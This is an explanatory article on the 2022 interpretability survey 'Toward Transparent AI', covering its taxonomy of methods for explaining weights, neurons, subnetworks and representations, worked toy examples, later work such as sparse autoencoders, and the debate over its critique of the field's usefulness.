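# "Toward Transparent AI": the 2022 survey by Räuker, Ho, Casper and Hadfield-Menell on interpreting the inside of neural networks

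## The survey and what it means by inner interpretability

*Toward Transparent AI* (2022) is a survey by Tilman Räuker, Anson Ho, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell of methods for explaining what happens inside neural networks. Neural networks, such as those behind image classifiers and chatbots, are programs whose behaviour comes from many numbers that a computer tunes on examples, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. The survey covers more than 300 works and sorts the methods by the part of the network they explain. It also criticizes this research for having given engineers little they could use.

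Räuker worked independently, with support from the Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker. Ho was at Epoch, a research group that studies trends in AI, and Casper and Hadfield-Menell were at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The byline marks the first three as joint authors, so the usual short citation, "Räuker et al.", reflects the order of the names more than any division of labour. Many readers associate the survey with Casper because he kept arguing for its position afterwards. In February 2023, under the username scasper, he began a twelve-part series of blog posts with *The Engineer’s Interpretability Sequence (EIS) I* (2023), and that May Filan (2023) interviewed him about it. Casper was then a PhD student working with Hadfield-Menell. He speaks only for himself in the series, so the other three have not put their names to claims that appear only there.

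The first version of "Toward Transparent AI" went online on 27 July 2022. Revisions followed on 5 September and 27 December, shortly after two deadlines for the conference that accepted the paper, the IEEE Conference on Secure and Trustworthy Machine Learning (SaTML). In its call for papers IEEE, a professional association of engineers, set 1 September as the deadline for submissions and 15 December for final copies. Among other things, the call invited papers that bring order to an established field by challenging long-held beliefs or offering a new taxonomy, and "Toward Transparent AI" attempts both. The conference met in Raleigh, North Carolina, from 8 to 10 February 2023. The survey is on pages 464 to 483 of the proceedings, according to dblp's *SaTML 2023* (2023), a bibliographic listing. The last revision dates from 18 August 2023. The authors reworded their critique between versions,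 so it matters which one a quotation comes from.

### The parts of a network

Take a small classifier that sorts photographs into cats and dogs. Each photograph is 32 pixels wide and 32 high, and every pixel has three numbers, for red, green and blue, so the classifier receives 3,072 numbers. These go to a first layer of 100 neurons. A neuron here is a very simple calculator. It multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and passes on the total if the total is positive and zero if it is not. In symbols, with inputs x₁ to xₙ, weights w₁ to wₙ and constant b, the output is

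a = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b).

That output, a, is the neuron's activation on the photograph. For example, a neuron might have two inputs, 0.8 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1, and a constant of −0.3. Its activation is then 1.6 − 0.5 − 0.3 = 0.8. If the second weight were −3, the total would be −0.2, so the neuron would output zero.

The second layer has 50 neurons, each of which takes the first layer's 100 activations as inputs. Two output neurons then turn the second layer's 50 activations into a score for "cat" and a score for "dog". With one weight per connection, the network has 307,200 + 5,000 + 100 = 312,300 weights. Training sets these weights, which start at random values. A computer runs labelled photographs through the network and repeatedly adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. After training, the weights stay fixed, while the activations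 differ from one photograph to the next.

For each photograph, the second layer produces 50 activations. The list, or vector, of these activations is the layer's latent representation of the photograph, and you can think of it as a point in a 50-dimensional space. If dog photographs land in one region of the space and cat photographs in another, the output neurons can easily separate them. A subnetwork is a subset of the neurons and weights that a researcher studies as a unit, such as a dozen neurons that respond to ears and the weights that connect them to the "dog" score.

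Most real image networks use convolutional layers, which need fewer weights. A convolutional layer applies one small set of weights at each position in the image and records the results in a grid called a feature map. Räuker and colleagues use "neuron" for both an element of a feature map and a unit of an ordinary layer like the ones above.

Anyone who has the classifier can print all 312,300 weights and every activation and still not know why it mistook a particular cat for a dog. This is usually what people mean when they call a network a black box.

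### Why a good test score is not enough

The standard way to judge a classifier is to count its correct answers on photographs not used in training. Suppose the cat-and-dog classifier's training and test photographs come from the same collection, in which almost every dog stands on grass and almost every cat sits indoors. A network that detects grass will then score nearly as well as one that detects dogs, so the test cannot distinguish them. Training can even favour the network that detects grass, since grass may well be easier to detect.

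Räuker and colleagues give three reasons for distrusting such scores. First, test sets seldom cover everything a system will meet in use, and in particular they tend to miss adversarial examples, which are inputs designed to make the system fail. Second, some faults, such as a harmful social bias, don't directly affect the score. Third, a user who discovers a fault may still not know where in the network to look for it or how to remove it. The owner of the grass-detecting classifier could collect photographs of dogs on sofas and retrain it, but would be guessing that this would help.

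For the authors, this is the case for interpretability, and the first of their six motives, open-ended evaluation, restates it in positive terms. They observe that every way of judging a system's performance is a proxy, short of putting the system to use. This applies to interpretability too, since an account of what a neuron does is also indirect evidence about how the system will behave next year in someone else's hands. The argument therefore supports adding a proxy with different blind spots, but it does not show that the new one is more reliable. In their view, interpretability is distinctive because it lets a person look for flaws without deciding beforehand which flaws to test for. They call this ability unique by comparison with "standard evaluation methods" (August 2023 version). That qualification is needed because, in the same version, they recommend synthesizing adversarial examples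 as a particularly general way to find unknown failures, and some techniques of that kind do not require looking inside the network.

Two more motives concern failures. Working out why a model gave a wrong answer teaches researchers what such failures look like and how to detect them, and it may help regulators write sensible rules for systems in use. It can also help engineers fix the model. If they know that the classifier depends on grass, they can redesign it or train it further on the examples that exposed the problem. A fourth motive is accountability, because assigning responsibility for harm or misuse requires an accurate account of how the system behaved.

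Räuker and colleagues have misgivings about one motive for interpretability research, basic understanding. Better knowledge of models, data and algorithms could reduce the risks of systems in use and improve forecasts of where AI is heading. It could also help developers build more capable systems faster than anyone learns to oversee them. The survey therefore argues that interpretability research should aim to improve safety, not capabilities. It does not offer a way to tell in advance which findings will do which, and this is hard to predict for basic research.

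The last motive is to learn from networks that perform a task better than any person, since understanding how they do it might teach people something about the task. "Toward Transparent AI" calls this "microscope AI", following a 2020 overview by the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger. Researchers train a network, then study it to find patterns in the data. They could also rebuild its solution in a form that is easier to understand and check. This is by far the most demanding of the six motives. An engineer repairing the cat-and-dog classifier has to find one fault, but someone learning from a superhuman system has to follow its reasoning where no human expert can confirm the interpretation.

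### Where the inside begins

In the August 2023 version of "Toward Transparent AI", Räuker and colleagues define an interpretability method as any way of describing what an AI system computes "in human-understandable terms". An inner interpretability method does this for the network's internal structures and representations. Explanations of the data, the inputs, the outputs or the model as a whole do not count as inner. The general definition is very broad, since it leaves open who must understand the description and sets no standard of accuracy. Räuker and colleagues address accuracy separately, when they discuss how to test an interpretation.

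The word "inner" excludes input attribution from the survey. This popular technique estimates how much a network's "dog" score would change if each pixel in a photograph changed slightly, then colours the photograph to highlight the pixels that mattered most. It is excluded because its result describes the photograph, even though the calculation may run back through every layer of the network.

Suppose a researcher labels several thousand photographs "indoors" or "outdoors" and records the second layer's 50 activations for each. The researcher then trains a small separate model to predict the label from those 50 numbers alone. If the small model succeeds, the layer carries information about the photograph's setting, though this doesn't show that the classifier uses it. This method is called probing, and the survey covers it because it reveals something about a part of the network.

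So whether a method is in scope depends on what it explains, even when the mathematics is the same. The authors make this point about gradients, the rates of change behind many pixel maps. Researchers have mostly used gradients to score inputs, which is out of scope, but the survey includes work that uses the same kind of calculation to score neurons in a middle layer.

Self-explaining models, which are built or trained to give reasons along with their answers, fit less neatly. The survey classifies them under internal representations, which makes sense for a network that computes its decision and its explanation from the same latent representation. It makes less sense for a language model that is simply asked for its reasons, because the reply is another output and may have little to do with how the model reached its answer. Räuker et al. acknowledge in an early version that it is very unclear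 how accurately such replies explain a model's decisions, yet they include this case, which their own definition of inner interpretability excludes on a strict reading.

They also leave out black-box techniques, which use only inputs and outputs, and adversarial techniques, except where these are relevant to studying a network's insides. The survey covers neither "good old-fashioned AI" (programs that reason with explicit symbols and rules) nor neurosymbolic methods, which combine such rules with networks.

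Räuker and colleagues stress that they are not ranking inner methods above the ones they exclude, many of which they say have major advantages, and that a good toolbox needs variety. They give two reasons for focusing on inner methods. These methods attract a great deal of current interest, and they suit certain jobs, namely modifying a network by hand, reverse-engineering its solution, and detecting knowledge that it has but doesn't show in its behaviour, which could contribute to deception. The second reason is stronger, since somebody who wants to alter a particular weight needs to know what that weight does, and a map of pixels can't show that. Earlier surveys had also left a gap. Of those the paper lists, some dealt mainly with input attribution or with systems other than deep networks, others covered only language models or single neurons, and several dated from before 2020.

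By early 2023, a dataset compiled by the researcher Alon Jacovi held 5,199 papers on interpretability. Within AI safety, however, most of the attention went to a single line of work. Researchers writing in Distill, an online journal, and later at the AI company Anthropic had been studying circuits, which are subnetworks that can be understood as performing a specific task. When Räuker and his co-authors released the survey, they objected to this concentration, pointing out that only one of their 21 subsections on methods and hazards was about circuits and that it would be short-sighted to dwell on that one. The count is weak evidence, because they chose the subsections themselves, a few of the 21 describe hazards rather than methods, and in an early version the subsection on circuits refers readers to another one for circuits in transformers, the type of network behind modern language models.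 The range of work in the other subsections supports their point better. Much of it had little to do with circuits, and some had already helped people find biases in networks or edit them.

*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review of research that seeks an algorithm-level account of what a network computes, credits the survey for the notion of inner interpretability and treats mechanistic interpretability as one approach to it. Casper also co-wrote *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), a research agenda for that narrower field.

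## How the survey sorts methods: weights, neurons, subnetworks and representations

Räuker and colleagues sort methods first by the part of the network they explain: its weights, neurons, subnetworks or latent representations. Within each group, they separate intrinsic methods, which train the network to be easier to interpret, from post hoc methods, which are applied after training. Someone who has downloaded a trained model and can't afford to retrain it can use only the post hoc methods.

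A few subsections describe hazards, the survey's word for properties of networks that make a given kind of interpretation misleading. The table follows the headings of an early version, which has 20 subsections on methods and hazards. The authors counted 21 when they released the survey.

| Part explained | Intrinsic | Post hoc | Both | Hazard |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Weights | continual learning | weight masking | | frivolous weights |
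| Neurons | continual learning | dataset-based methods; feature synthesis; neural perturbation; gradient-based attribution | | polysemantic neurons; frivolous neurons |
| Subnetworks | sparsity; modularity | modular partitionings; circuit analysis | | |
| Representations | self-explaining models; adversarial training; disentanglement | concept vectors; probing | tokens and attention | |

Continual learning means training a network on new tasks without it forgetting the old ones. The survey includes it because some techniques make particular weights or neurons specialize in particular tasks, so they can be interpreted in terms of those tasks. Modularity means building a network from separate modules, while modular partitioning looks for modules in a network that has already been trained. Disentanglement trains a layer so that each neuron stands for one concept. A concept vector is a direction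 in latent space that stands for a concept in a network that wasn't trained for disentanglement. "Tokens and attention" covers transformers, which split text into pieces called tokens and use a mechanism called attention to pass information between them.

### One example at four levels

Suppose a convolutional network sorts photographs into a hundred classes, including "dog", and a researcher wants to know how it recognizes dogs.

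One way in is to look for the weights that dog recognition needs, which is called weight masking. Each weight wᵢ gets a switch mᵢ, equal to 1 if the weight stays and 0 if it goes, and the network runs with mᵢwᵢ in place of wᵢ. The weights themselves stay frozen. A computer trains only the switches, to minimize

(error in telling dogs from everything else) + λ × (number of switches set to 1),

where λ sets how strongly the procedure favours removing weights. An on-off switch has no slope for training to follow. A common solution is to give each switch a score, turn the switch on when the score is above zero, and treat the jump at zero as a smooth curve when adjusting the scores. If 2% of the weights survive and the network still recognizes dogs, those weights form a subnetwork that is sufficient for the task.

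The full network may still work differently from the subnetwork. Suppose two of the deleted weights were adding 3 and −3 to the dog score. Deleting both changes nothing, so the mask leaves them out, but deleting either one alone would shift the score by 3. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) argue from this kind of cancellation in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* that an explanation should hold up when researchers remove any combination of the supposedly idle parts, not just all of them at once. A mask also doesn't reveal what the remaining weights compute, such as whether they detect dogs or grass.

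Network dissection, one of the dataset-based methods, can show what a single neuron responds to. It needs photographs in which people have labelled every pixel with the thing it belongs to. The researcher picks one feature map, which dissection treats as one neuron, stretches its grid to the size of the photograph, and marks the pixels where the activation exceeds a threshold. The neuron's score for "dog" is the number of pixels that are both marked and labelled as dog, divided by the number that are either. If 200 pixels are marked, 250 show a dog, and 150 are in both groups, the two groups together cover 200 + 250 − 150 = 300 pixels. The score is then 150/300 = 0.5, where a perfect match would be 1.

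Later researchers extended the method to logical combinations of labels. If the other 50 active pixels all lie on a cat that takes up 60 pixels, then "dog or cat" covers 310 pixels, including all 200 active ones. The score rises to 200/310, or about 0.65, so the neuron fits "dog or cat" better than "dog". The method's main weakness is that it can only return labels that are in the dataset. If nobody labelled leashes, a leash detector will probably score as a mediocre dog detector. The choice of photographs matters too. Sharkey and colleagues cite an experiment on the language model BERT in which people assigned very different meanings to the same direction in its activations, depending on which dataset the examples came from.

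Dissection gives only a correlation, so the researcher next tries ablation, which means switching off part of a network to see what changes. If a neuron reliably and uniquely detects dogs, setting it to zero should make the network worse at recognizing dogs and leave its performance on other classes roughly unchanged. This is causal evidence, but it can mislead when another neuron does the same job. Suppose the network gets 90% of dog photographs right with neuron A, neuron B or both, and 50% with neither. Ablating A alone leaves accuracy at 90%, so a researcher might wrongly conclude that A has nothing to do with dogs. To address this, Räuker and colleagues mention Shapley values, which average a neuron's contribution over all the orders in which the neurons could be added back. A contributes 40 percentage points if it is added first and none if it is added second, so its Shapley value is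 20, as is B's. With thousands of neurons there are too many orders to check, so researchers have to estimate the average from a sample.

Circuit analysis studies how a neuron comes to respond to something like a dog. The best-known example is *Zoom In* (2020), in which Olah, Cammarata and colleagues studied an image classifier called InceptionV1 and found a neuron that responds to dog heads in any pose. They first interpreted individual neurons by generating images that activate them strongly and by finding real photographs that do the same. Then they read the weights between the neurons. A positive weight means that the earlier neuron excites the later one, and a negative weight means that it inhibits it. This let them trace how the network combines eyes, snout, fur and tongue into a dog head.

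Suppose, using invented numbers, that a dog-head neuron computes max(0, snout + fur − 1.2), where "snout" and "fur" are earlier neurons whose activations are 0 or 1. It outputs 0.8 when both are active and 0 otherwise. A person can therefore see from the weights that they implement something close to a logical AND.

This interpretation is only as good as the labels on the earlier neurons. If "fur" also responds to carpets, the account of the dog head is wrong as well. Olah and colleagues tested their theory of a simpler case, neurons that detect curves, by setting all the weights by hand to match it. The handmade detectors largely behaved like the originals, though the researchers acknowledge that they don't understand the role of many smaller weights into the original neurons. Even a correct account of the dog-head neuron wouldn't show whether the network also recognizes dogs in some other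 way, such as by the grass in the image.

Finally, the researcher can test whether a middle layer already carries the information that the picture contains a dog. This takes a probe like the earlier one for indoor and outdoor scenes, but with each photograph labeled as showing a dog or not.

If the probe fails, the information may still be in the layer, in a form too complicated for a small model to pick up. If it succeeds, it may have detected something that merely accompanies dogs. Even when the information is about dogs, the network may not use it. For example, a probe might be able to tell spaniels from terriers even though the network never has to name a breed. Räuker and colleagues cite work that demonstrated this problem and called for rigorous controls. One simple control is to train the same probe on shuffled labels to see how much of its success comes from its own capacity to learn.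 The survey also cites a later study that tested use more directly, by manipulating the data to see whether the information affected the network's performance.

### The hazards

Engineers who compress networks have long known that they can often delete the great majority of a network's weights with little or no loss of accuracy, though the network sometimes needs a little retraining afterwards. Räuker and colleagues call such weights frivolous. A detailed explanation of a frivolous weight does not help explain how the network behaves.

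A frivolous neuron is either prunable, meaning an engineer can remove it, or redundant, meaning an engineer can merge it with others. For example, if two neurons always have the same activation a, and the next layer gives them weights 2 and 3, that layer receives 2a + 3a = 5a, so a single neuron with weight 5 could replace both. Ablation is misleading in this case because deleting one of the two changes the output, which makes each neuron seem to contribute something of its own.

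An obvious remedy is to compress the network before interpreting it, but the survey cites mixed evidence on whether this helps. One study found that the neurons remaining after compression were easier to interpret, while another dissected pruned networks and found no improvement.

Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features, are a bigger problem because they may be useful to the network. InceptionV1 has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. Olah and colleagues checked that it was not responding to some subtle quality that cats and cars share. Images generated to activate it show whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. The researchers suspect that networks pack more features into a layer than it has neurons, which is called superposition. If they are right, one cannot simply prune these neurons.

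Polysemantic neurons interfere with the methods in different ways. Dissection gives a neuron that responds to both dogs and cars a poor score for each. Olah and colleagues point out that in a circuit, a connection between two neurons with five meanings each amounts to 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. A probe that reads the whole layer is less affected, since it can combine many neurons to detect dogs even if none of them responds only to dogs.

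The survey applies the label "hazard" unevenly. It has no hazard subsection on attention, even though Räuker and colleagues warn that attention patterns may not faithfully explain what the network computes and that relying on them too much can be hazardous.

### Methods that fall between the categories

Räuker and colleagues acknowledge that sorting methods by part of the network splits up related ones. Continual learning appears under weights, for methods that let some weights change more than others as new tasks arrive, and again under neurons, for methods that usually add new neurons for each task. Weight masking is listed under weights, although it produces a subnetwork, and reappears as a tool for circuit analysis. These overlaps make methods harder to look up, but cross-references can solve that.

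Sparse autoencoders are harder to place. They became popular after the survey, and by 2025 Sharkey and colleagues could describe the family they belong to as the most popular unsupervised way of breaking a network into parts. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that a researcher trains on the activations of a larger one. It takes a layer's vector x, perhaps 50 numbers long, and computes a much longer list f, of perhaps 400 numbers. From f it then produces x̂, an attempt to reconstruct x. Training minimizes

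‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + … + f₄₀₀),

where the entries of f can't be negative. The first term rewards an accurate reconstruction and the second rewards keeping most of f at zero. The hope is that each entry of f will then stand for one concept, so that a neuron responding to dogs and cars gives way to one entry for dogs and another for cars.

Sparse autoencoders do a kind of disentanglement, which the survey classifies as intrinsic. But the larger network they are used to study has finished training and doesn't change, so the method is post hoc. The survey's subsection on disentanglement does include autoencoders, but there the autoencoder is itself the network that researchers want to understand. Sparse autoencoders fit better in the subsection on concept vectors, which Räuker and colleagues describe as post hoc solutions to the same type of problem as disentanglement. Most of the work in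 that subsection starts with a concept and looks for its direction, but one study found directions first and then asked what they meant, which is how people use sparse autoencoders.

The survey's disentanglement subsection cites a proof that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible without built-in assumptions about both the model and the data. This still applies to sparse autoencoders, which assume that only a few features are active at once. Sharkey and colleagues doubt that sparsity is a good proxy for interpretability when researchers push it far enough, because a single feature, such as "dog", may then split into several narrower ones, such as individual breeds.

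For *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI trained small transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero. Under the survey's scheme, this is sparsity, an intrinsic method for subnetworks. To find the circuit for each of 20 simple tasks, they then trained switches much like those in weight masking, except that each switch controlled a neuron or a similar unit. They replaced the activation of each deleted unit with its average. The resulting circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted text equally well. The circuit for choosing whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark had 12 units and 9 connections. Deleting only the units in a circuit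 badly damaged performance on its task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

The study of pruned networks that found no gain measured something different, so it doesn't necessarily conflict with this result. It used dissection, which tests whether single neurons match labelled concepts, whereas Gao and colleagues counted connections. They acknowledge that compactness doesn't fully capture what people mean by interpretability. They also hand-picked the three circuits they studied because these seemed simple. Still, one of the circuits led to a correct prediction. It counts nested brackets by averaging over all the text so far, which suggested that a very long list would dilute the signal and make the model close the list wrongly. The model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability.

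Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense ones of comparable ability, so Gao and colleagues tried training a sparse model alongside an existing dense one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two. When they changed a unit for quotation marks in the sparse model and carried the change across the bridge, the dense model became much more likely to output the other kind of mark. The survey's definitions of intrinsic and post hoc methods work best when there is only one network. Here, as with sparse autoencoders, the label depends on which network one is trying to explain, because the training is intrinsic for the sparse model and post hoc for the dense one.

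Another line of work takes apart the weights of a finished network. Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, proposed splitting a network's weights into components that add up to the original, so that each input needs as few components as possible and each component is as simple as possible. Every component was as large as the whole network, which used a great deal of memory. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) introduced a cheaper form that writes each weight matrix W as

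W = u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + … + Δ,

where Δ is a small remainder. Each term uᵥvᵥᵀ, for v = 1, 2 and so on, detects one pattern in the incoming activations and adds one pattern to what comes out. In the dog network, a term might detect snout and fur together and raise the activation for "dog head".

Bushnaq and colleagues applied a refined version of the method to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. This produced about 10,000 active terms, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. To test whether the other terms were idle, they weakened them both at random and in combinations chosen to do the most damage. Under random weakening, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. When they searched for a harmful combination, the output had changed moderately after 20 steps and bore little relation to the original after 160. Bushnaq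 and colleagues don't think complete resistance to deliberate weakening is desirable, but the result means that the other terms count as idle only when the search for harmful combinations is limited.

By the survey's rules, this is a post hoc method for weights. It fits that category poorly, because the weight methods of 2022 kept or discarded existing weights, whereas these terms are patterns spread over a whole matrix. In attention layers, they typically span several attention heads, the parallel units built into the architecture. Bushnaq and colleagues also link the terms into circuits, so the method belongs in the subnetwork category too. The method in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) fits the weights category neatly because it tests single weights. The paper found that a substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in sparse transformers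 have their own interpretation, far more than in dense models.

### Other ways to divide the field

Parameter decomposition is hard to place in the survey's categories, and it also raises a more basic problem. Sorting methods by part works if researchers know what the parts are, and weights and neurons are the parts that a network's designers put there. In a review published in *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* in September 2025, Sharkey and colleagues argue that networks do not naturally divide along those lines. Their scheme therefore starts by finding the right parts. This step, which they call decomposition, includes both sparse autoencoders and intrinsic methods such as training with sparse weights. Researchers then describe what each part does and test the description. Sharkey and colleagues call these three steps reverse engineering and contrast them with concept-based interpretability,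 in which researchers start from a concept and look for the parts that correspond to it.

Probing for "dog" is clearly concept-based, and circuit analysis is reverse engineering. Dissection is a mixture, since it starts from a neuron but draws its answers from a fixed list of concepts. The 2025 review's scheme improves most clearly on the survey's in its treatment of ablation. Räuker and colleagues list ablation beside dissection as a post hoc method for neurons, but in the dog example it was used to check what dissection had suggested. A scheme with a separate step for testing makes it obvious when a researcher has skipped that step. Casper is an author of both works, but the 2025 review includes a disclaimer that it doesn't necessarily reflect the views of any individual author, so it doesn't show that he has abandoned the earlier taxonomy.

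*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) organizes methods by what researchers are trying to do. Its chapter on extracting features covers both sparse autoencoders and weight-sparse training, with the intrinsic methods grouped at the end. The two techniques have the same purpose, but the 2022 taxonomy would separate them by the part of the network they target and by when they are applied. Other chapters cover how networks change during training and which training examples led to a given behaviour. Neither topic has an obvious place among weights, neurons, subnetworks and representations, because both concern how a network came to be the way it is.

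## The argument that interpretability research gave engineers little they could use

After cataloguing the methods, Räuker and colleagues criticize the research that produced them. They do this under several headings, but the argument comes down to five premises:

1. The test of an interpretability tool is whether it helps people diagnose and fix models.
2. Papers often treat a hypothesis about a network as a conclusion.
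3. Papers tend to show only their best results.
4. Researchers demonstrate their methods on toy models, often with many hours of expert work.
5. Practitioners rarely use the tools.

Someone who rejects the first premise could accept that nobody uses the tools and still think researchers were learning a lot. Untested hypotheses and hand-picked results are still a problem, because they are faults in basic science too.

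The authors' wording became harsher and then partly softened. In the July 2022 version of the survey, they wrote that interpretability studies "typically fail" to show actionable insights, but also that many tools had proven their worth. In the December 2022 version, they called the field "largely unproductive". Two months later Casper, posting as scasper, wrote that the research was "not very productive and may be on course to stay this way", though he admitted that he had phrased this as bait. In May 2023 he told Filan that the field did not reliably produce tools for finding and fixing faults, but that this was normal for a young field. In the closing section of the August 2023 version, the authors wrote of "few tools and insights" and called for exploratory work to continue, but they kept "largely unproductive" in the abstract.

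### Should usefulness be the test?

One objection is that basic science often becomes useful late and indirectly. Filan suggested to Casper that if people are going to rely on neural networks for important work, a science of what happens inside them seems valuable in itself. Casper agreed that it could be, but he thought highly capable AI might arrive soon, which would leave little time for indirect benefits. He also thought most interpretability research within AI safety already aimed at basic understanding, so he was arguing for a better balance. He added that applications show whether a field is making progress, whereas the value of exploration is unclear until someone applies the results.

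The point about feedback is the strongest of these because it doesn't depend on a forecast about AI. However, researchers also get feedback when a prediction proves correct, even if they repair nothing. Gao and colleagues, for instance, learned that their account of the circuit was at least partly right when their prediction about very long lists proved correct.

Casper also said that people had been making much the same case for basic interpretability research since about 2017, and that he had seen no particularly remarkable progress from it. He acknowledged that this was a very general claim.

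Ryan Greenblatt, then at the AI safety group Redwood Research, addressed the same question in the comments on scasper's first post. Greenblatt argued that the lack of useful tools today is not very worrying if researchers have a clear plan that still lacks a component, but is more worrying if they only have a rough idea that this sort of work must help somehow. Greenblatt thought such rough ideas were very common and could lead to a poor allocation of effort, but did not conclude that the bet was bad overall.

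Casper asked for an example of a worked-out plan, and the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda offered the work on superposition. Nanda thought that researchers had to understand superposition before they could properly understand circuits in language models, and that Anthropic was working on it for this reason. This is a reasonable defence of research with no immediate use, as long as somebody eventually checks whether understanding superposition helps.

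### From a hypothesis to a conclusion

Suppose a researcher suspects that a neuron is an "X-detector", where X might be dogs. Räuker and colleagues describe three levels of evidence for such a claim.

The weakest evidence that a neuron detects X is that a picture generated to excite the neuron looks like X to the person viewing it. The resemblance is a good reason to form the hypothesis, but it doesn't test the hypothesis.

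A better approach is to make a prediction and check it, for example that the neuron will be more active on photographs with dogs than on those without. "Toward Transparent AI" also places improvements in a numerical stand-in for interpretability at this level. Casper has since criticized one of his own earlier papers for judging ways of grouping neurons by such stand-ins alone.

The best evidence for an interpretation comes from using it to do something with the network, such as designing a new adversarial example, editing the network by hand to change its behaviour in a predictable way, or reverse-engineering part of it. For example, if a neuron detects dogs and raises the "dog" score, then pasting a small patch that excites the neuron onto a photograph of a cat should push the network towards answering "dog".

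This ranking combines usefulness and faithfulness, but an explanation can have one without the other. An engineer might believe that a neuron detects grass and delete it, after which the classifier stops mistaking cats on lawns for dogs. The repair worked, but the neuron may also have responded to collars, in which case the explanation was incomplete and the engineer accidentally removed that response too. A faithful account of a neuron, meanwhile, may not suggest any repair. A successful use of an explanation is strong evidence for it only if the use would probably have failed had the explanation been wrong.

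In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) gave a well-known example of an explanation failing a simple test. They studied the pixel maps that input attribution produces for image classifiers. They replaced a classifier's trained weights with random ones, starting at the output and working back, and redrew the map at each stage. If a map depends on what the network learned, randomizing the weights should change it a great deal.

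Maps made from plain gradients changed when the network was randomized, as did maps from GradCAM, a method based on gradients at the last convolutional layer. But maps from Guided Backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero on the way back through the network, stayed the same however much of the network was random. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that outlines shapes in a picture without using a trained network. Engineers can't use such maps to debug a network because the maps don't depend on its weights.

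Some other methods gave less clear results. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. Its map still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks of layers had random weights, but the signs of the pixel scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the answer, were unrelated to the original ones. Someone judging the map by eye could easily have missed this.

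Adebayo and colleagues also trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks got more than 95% of the training examples right. Shuffled labels have no real pattern to learn, so the networks could only have memorized them. Guided Backpropagation still highlighted most of the handwritten digit, which made its explanation look plausible.

These results show that judging explanations by eye is risky. But they concern input attribution, which the survey leaves out, so they are not direct evidence about methods for explaining neurons or circuits.

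Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, provide more direct evidence. They looked at which sentences from four collections of text most strongly activated particular neurons in the final layer of the language model BERT. For neuron 221, the pattern differed between collections. Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, its top sentences included several asking about the meaning of a song, so someone who saw only those results might naturally have labelled it a song-title neuron. In a set of passages from Wikipedia, its top sentences described historical events and began with a date, such as 15 September 1940. In a collection of novels, they described people taking out a document, a business card or a walkie-talkie.

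The same was true of other neurons. The researchers picked 25 at random and had two people look for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without telling them whether a set contained the sentences that most activated a neuron or random ones. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the source of the text, and each neuron had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns across the four collections. Random directions in BERT's activation space produced patterns about as often as neurons did, in 82% of sets.

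Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to how BERT arranges sentences in its embedding space. It places similar sentences close together, and each dataset occupies its own region. The sentences furthest along almost any direction therefore tend to be close to each other and to have something in common. A person who reads ten of them finds a real pattern, but it may describe only that part of the dataset, not what the neuron encodes in general.

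This creates a problem for the middle level of evidence. A researcher who checked only Quora questions might well have confirmed that neuron 221 responds more to questions about songs, and would have seen the error only by testing other kinds of text. Räuker and colleagues allow for this by holding that a test supports an interpretation only for the kind of data it used.

Both studies show that untested explanations can mislead people. Neither measures how often researchers publish such explanations, so they don't establish the survey's claim that the problem is pervasive. Researchers interested in interpretability, many of them at Google, devised these tests and published the failures, which also counts in the field's favour.

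One of Casper's readers raised a related objection, that Redwood Research had already developed a rigorous way to test hypotheses, called causal scrubbing. A researcher states which information each part of a network is thought to use. A computer then replaces that part's activations with ones from other inputs that should be equivalent if the hypothesis is right. For example, if a dog-head neuron depends only on snout and fur, swapping in activations from another photograph with the same snout and fur but a different background should make no difference. If performance drops sharply, the hypothesis has left out something important.

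Casper called causal scrubbing highly valuable, though he warned of pitfalls. He told Filan that research into a network's mechanisms has two steps, proposing a hypothesis and testing it, and that causal scrubbing makes progress on testing. He considered proposing the hypothesis much harder, perhaps as hard as getting a computer to write a program from a description of what it should do. He was in effect conceding that the field had begun to test hypotheses properly, and his complaint was now about how much human work it took to find them.

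Filan questioned the comparison because a researcher studying a network has its weights as well as a description of its task. This makes the job closer to translating a program from one language into another. Casper agreed that having the weights helps in practice, but added that program translation is also known to be hard.

### Selected results and toy models

Räuker and colleagues criticize papers for cherry-picking, by which they mean presenting a few striking successes without reporting how often the method fails. They cite about a dozen works in which methods performed well on only a fraction of examples. They worry that selective reporting makes methods look better than they are. It may also steer the field towards methods that explain only simple things. For instance, linking a concept to a single neuron makes a neat illustration, but linking it to a combination of neurons covers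 strictly more cases.

"Toward Transparent AI" recommends testing methods on neurons or tasks chosen at random, or chosen by someone trying to make the method fail. The researchers who studied BERT chose neurons at random, so their result is evidence about the model's neurons in general. If they had published only their findings on neuron 221, readers could have dismissed it as an oddity.

A correct explanation of one hand-picked circuit still shows that explaining a circuit is possible. "Toward Transparent AI" accepts that such examples are useful as illustrations, and asks researchers to say when a method works only in limited cases. Gao and colleagues did roughly this with their hand-picked circuits. Disclosure takes little effort, so there seems to be no good reason to resist this part of the critique.

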